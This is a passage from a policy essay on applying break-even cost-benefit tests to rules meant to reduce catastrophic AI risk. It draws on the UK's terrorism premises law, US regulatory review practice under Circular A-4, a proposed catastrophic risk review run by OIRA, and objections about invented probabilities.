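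British ministers faced this problem with a counter-terrorism law that requires venues to prepare for attacks. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2023) reviewed an early version and objected that officials had given no evidence that it would reduce terrorism at small venues. The Home Office's final assessment, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024), put the net cost at £1,814 million. At HSE's value, the law would have to prevent about 800 deaths to break even on deaths alone, which is 36 times the number killed in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing.

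The committee rated the final assessment fit for purpose, and the bill became law on 3 April 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act*. Parliament had other reasons to pass it, including injuries, public fear and a duty to the victims' families. Still, the example suggests that politicians will pass a safety law they want despite a large negative total.

It would also be hard to tell from experience whether such a law had worked. CREST's *Evaluation approaches for the protection of venues and public spaces from terrorism* calls this the challenge of "measuring a negative", since evaluators must estimate what would have happened without the measure. For a disaster as rare as extinction, a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the law had worked.

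That leaves expert judgement. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, which questioned 24 experts in rounds. The experts were uncertain how well legal measures would work and expressed limited optimism.

A rule's effect can also fade. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing a frontier capability falls as hardware and algorithms improve, giving more groups a reason to acquire it. Suppose a $10 million rule runs for ten years but keeps groups from acquiring a dangerous capability for only the first two. To save the same ten expected lives, it must cut the annual risk by one in 260,000 during those two years, five times the one in 1.3 million needed if it worked for all ten.

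Some rules could increase the risk they are meant to reduce. Compliance work might take safety staff away from research, or a law might slow down careful developers and let a reckless one get ahead. If the UK's preferred option had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 3 in a million, a 30% chance of doing nothing, and a 10% chance of raising it by 10 in a million, the expected cut would be 0.8 in a million. That is less than a third of what the option needs to break even, although it would be far more likely to help than to harm.

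### Lost innovation and ordinary benefits

The UK appraisal mentioned lost innovation and investment but left them out of its totals. British businesses spent £62.8 billion on AI and related labour in 2020. If the preferred option also cost the country 1% of that amount each year, its ten-year cost would rise by about £5.2 billion after discounting. The cut in risk needed to break even would rise from 2.6 to 42 in a million.

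Delay can cause deaths as well as financial losses. If slower adoption of medical AI led to 18 more deaths a year, the preferred option would have to save twice as many lives to break even as it otherwise would.

But safety can also protect innovation. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* treats AI accidents as a recurring cost and argues that countries that manage them well could overtake the winners of the initial race. If a rule prevents an accident that would have turned customers against AI, the growth it preserves is a benefit. An analyst who counts lost innovation as a cost should also look for this benefit.

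Ordinary benefits lower the threshold in the same way. If better incident reporting costs $10 million a year and saves $9 million in routine failures, catastrophe prevention has to justify only the remaining $1 million. For the disaster that kills 1.3 million people, the required cut in probability falls to one in 13 million. IFP, a US think tank, applies similar reasoning to the risks of automating AI research. It favours policies that would be useful even if that automation proves unlikely, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and do not put cautious companies at a disadvantage. It lists 23 measures, including more transparency from developers and legal protection for whistleblowers. This is a sensible way to choose first steps, but it helps less with an expensive measure, such as delaying a powerful model, whose value depends mostly on preventing a catastrophe.

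### Building the test into regulatory review

US agencies can use break-even tests without a new law. The reinstated 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends a break-even calculation when agencies cannot quantify important effects. The Biden administration's draft revision gave catastrophes as an example. If an agency could estimate the damage from a catastrophe but not how much a rule would change its probability, it could calculate how large that change had to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs.

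Researchers have begun to apply break-even tests to AI. RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page lists an October 2025 report on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

The larger gap is that nobody has to run the test on a rule no agency has proposed. Livermore's Catastrophic Risk Review, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, is meant to fill it. He gives three reasons agencies neglect catastrophes. First, legal authority is scattered or missing, and no agency leads on advanced AI as the Environmental Protection Agency does on pollution. Second, most of the people at risk live abroad or are not yet born, so they have no vote. Third, people reason badly about very small probabilities.

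Under Livermore's proposal, the president would order the review and OIRA would run it with a group from other agencies. The public would have at least one chance to comment. Officials would first work through the backlog of neglected risks, then update their findings regularly. They could recommend regulations, research funding, new legislation or better methods of analysis. Livermore wants them to look for measures with net benefits rather than follow a precautionary rule that would justify action regardless of cost.

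OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under George W. Bush it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters", including one that urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats. Under Barack Obama it coordinated a review of existing rules that led to several hundred proposed changes, with promised savings of billions of dollars. Livermore concedes that neither effort had overwhelming results and both may have distracted agencies from better projects. He also warns that OIRA is already overstretched and would need more money.

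Break-even tests would suit the early stages of such a review. Staff could calculate the required cut in risk for 50 possible measures in a few weeks, then focus on those whose cuts looked achievable. They would still have to find out what each measure could do. A president who opposed AI regulation could also decline to start the review.

### Whether cost-benefit duties could block a frontier rule

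Past practice suggests that weak estimates of costs and benefits rarely stop a rule, though some supporters of AI regulation fear that agencies' duty to analyse both could stop a frontier rule because the costs are easier to count. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, says agencies withdraw about 6% of the rules they send to the office, for all reasons combined. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 major rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 quantified at least some costs and some benefits.

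Courts have also been tolerant. They can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", but they usually accept a contested estimate if the agency explains it. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a rule on collecting financial data, although the regulator had not quantified its value in preventing crises. The judges wrote that the law does not require agencies to "measure the immeasurable". Regulators could defend a rule requiring AI developers to report safety tests on similar grounds.

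That record predates two changes. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. This makes it harder for an agency to regulate frontier AI under an old statute, though it does not directly change how judges review a cost-benefit analysis. In January 2025 an executive order required agencies to offset the cost of new rules with repeals. A break-even test can't help an agency meet that requirement, because benefits don't count towards it. Unless a rule qualifies for the national security exemption, the offset requirement is now a more serious obstacle than the cost-benefit analysis.

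### The objection that the probabilities are invented

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows whether a law cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in a million or one in a billion. A break-even test still requires a guess, but the minister makes it instead of the analyst and may be worse at it.

The usual reply is that a minister who rejects a rule is also guessing. Turning down a $10 million rule because it costs too much implies a belief that it would save less than one expected life a year. Putting the threshold in writing lets others challenge that belief. Gilson quotes Jones making a related argument, that action is justified because the risk is "there and not zero" and life is so valuable. That argument doesn't by itself justify any particular rule. A 1% risk is a reason to look for measures that reduce it, but an ineffective measure is worth nothing at any level of risk, and Jones himself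 makes the justified spending depend on how effective it is.

The test is most useful when the threshold lies outside the range that informed people consider possible. The central regulator's threshold of 52%, calculated from the superforecasters' figures, is one such case. When the threshold falls in the middle of the range, as it often will, officials learn which fact they most need to investigate, but not what to decide.

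### The objection that the test could justify anything

If a catastrophe would cost £134 trillion, even a £10 billion law would break even by lowering the probability of catastrophe by only 75 in a million. Critics worry that supporters of any rule could claim an effect that small, and nobody could prove them wrong.

If officials count only people alive today, there is a limit to the benefit they can attribute to rules that reduce extinction risk. At £2 million a life, removing the entire extinction risk that superforecasters estimate would be worth about £14 billion to the UK over a decade, while removing the risk that specialists estimate would be worth about £530 billion. All the rules aimed at that risk have to share the total, because officials cannot count preventing the same disaster as a benefit of two laws. The limit varies 37-fold with the choice of forecasters, and it disappears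 if officials add the value of everyone who might ever be born.

Comparing measures with each other is a stricter test. If spending £100 million on testing models cuts the risk more than spending the same amount on licensing them, testing should get the money first, even if both pass the break-even test. The UK government already uses such comparisons for defence, where it can rarely put a price on the benefit. It also tells officials to reduce their estimates of benefits, because appraisals tend to be too optimistic.

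Opponents of a rule can also exploit tiny probabilities. An opponent could assert, without evidence, that the central regulator would drive developers abroad and so raise the risk of extinction by 56 in a million. That would cancel the entire reduction in risk that the regulator needs to break even. Officials should ask both sides to explain, step by step, how the rule would change what developers do, and to give evidence that similar rules have had that effect elsewhere.
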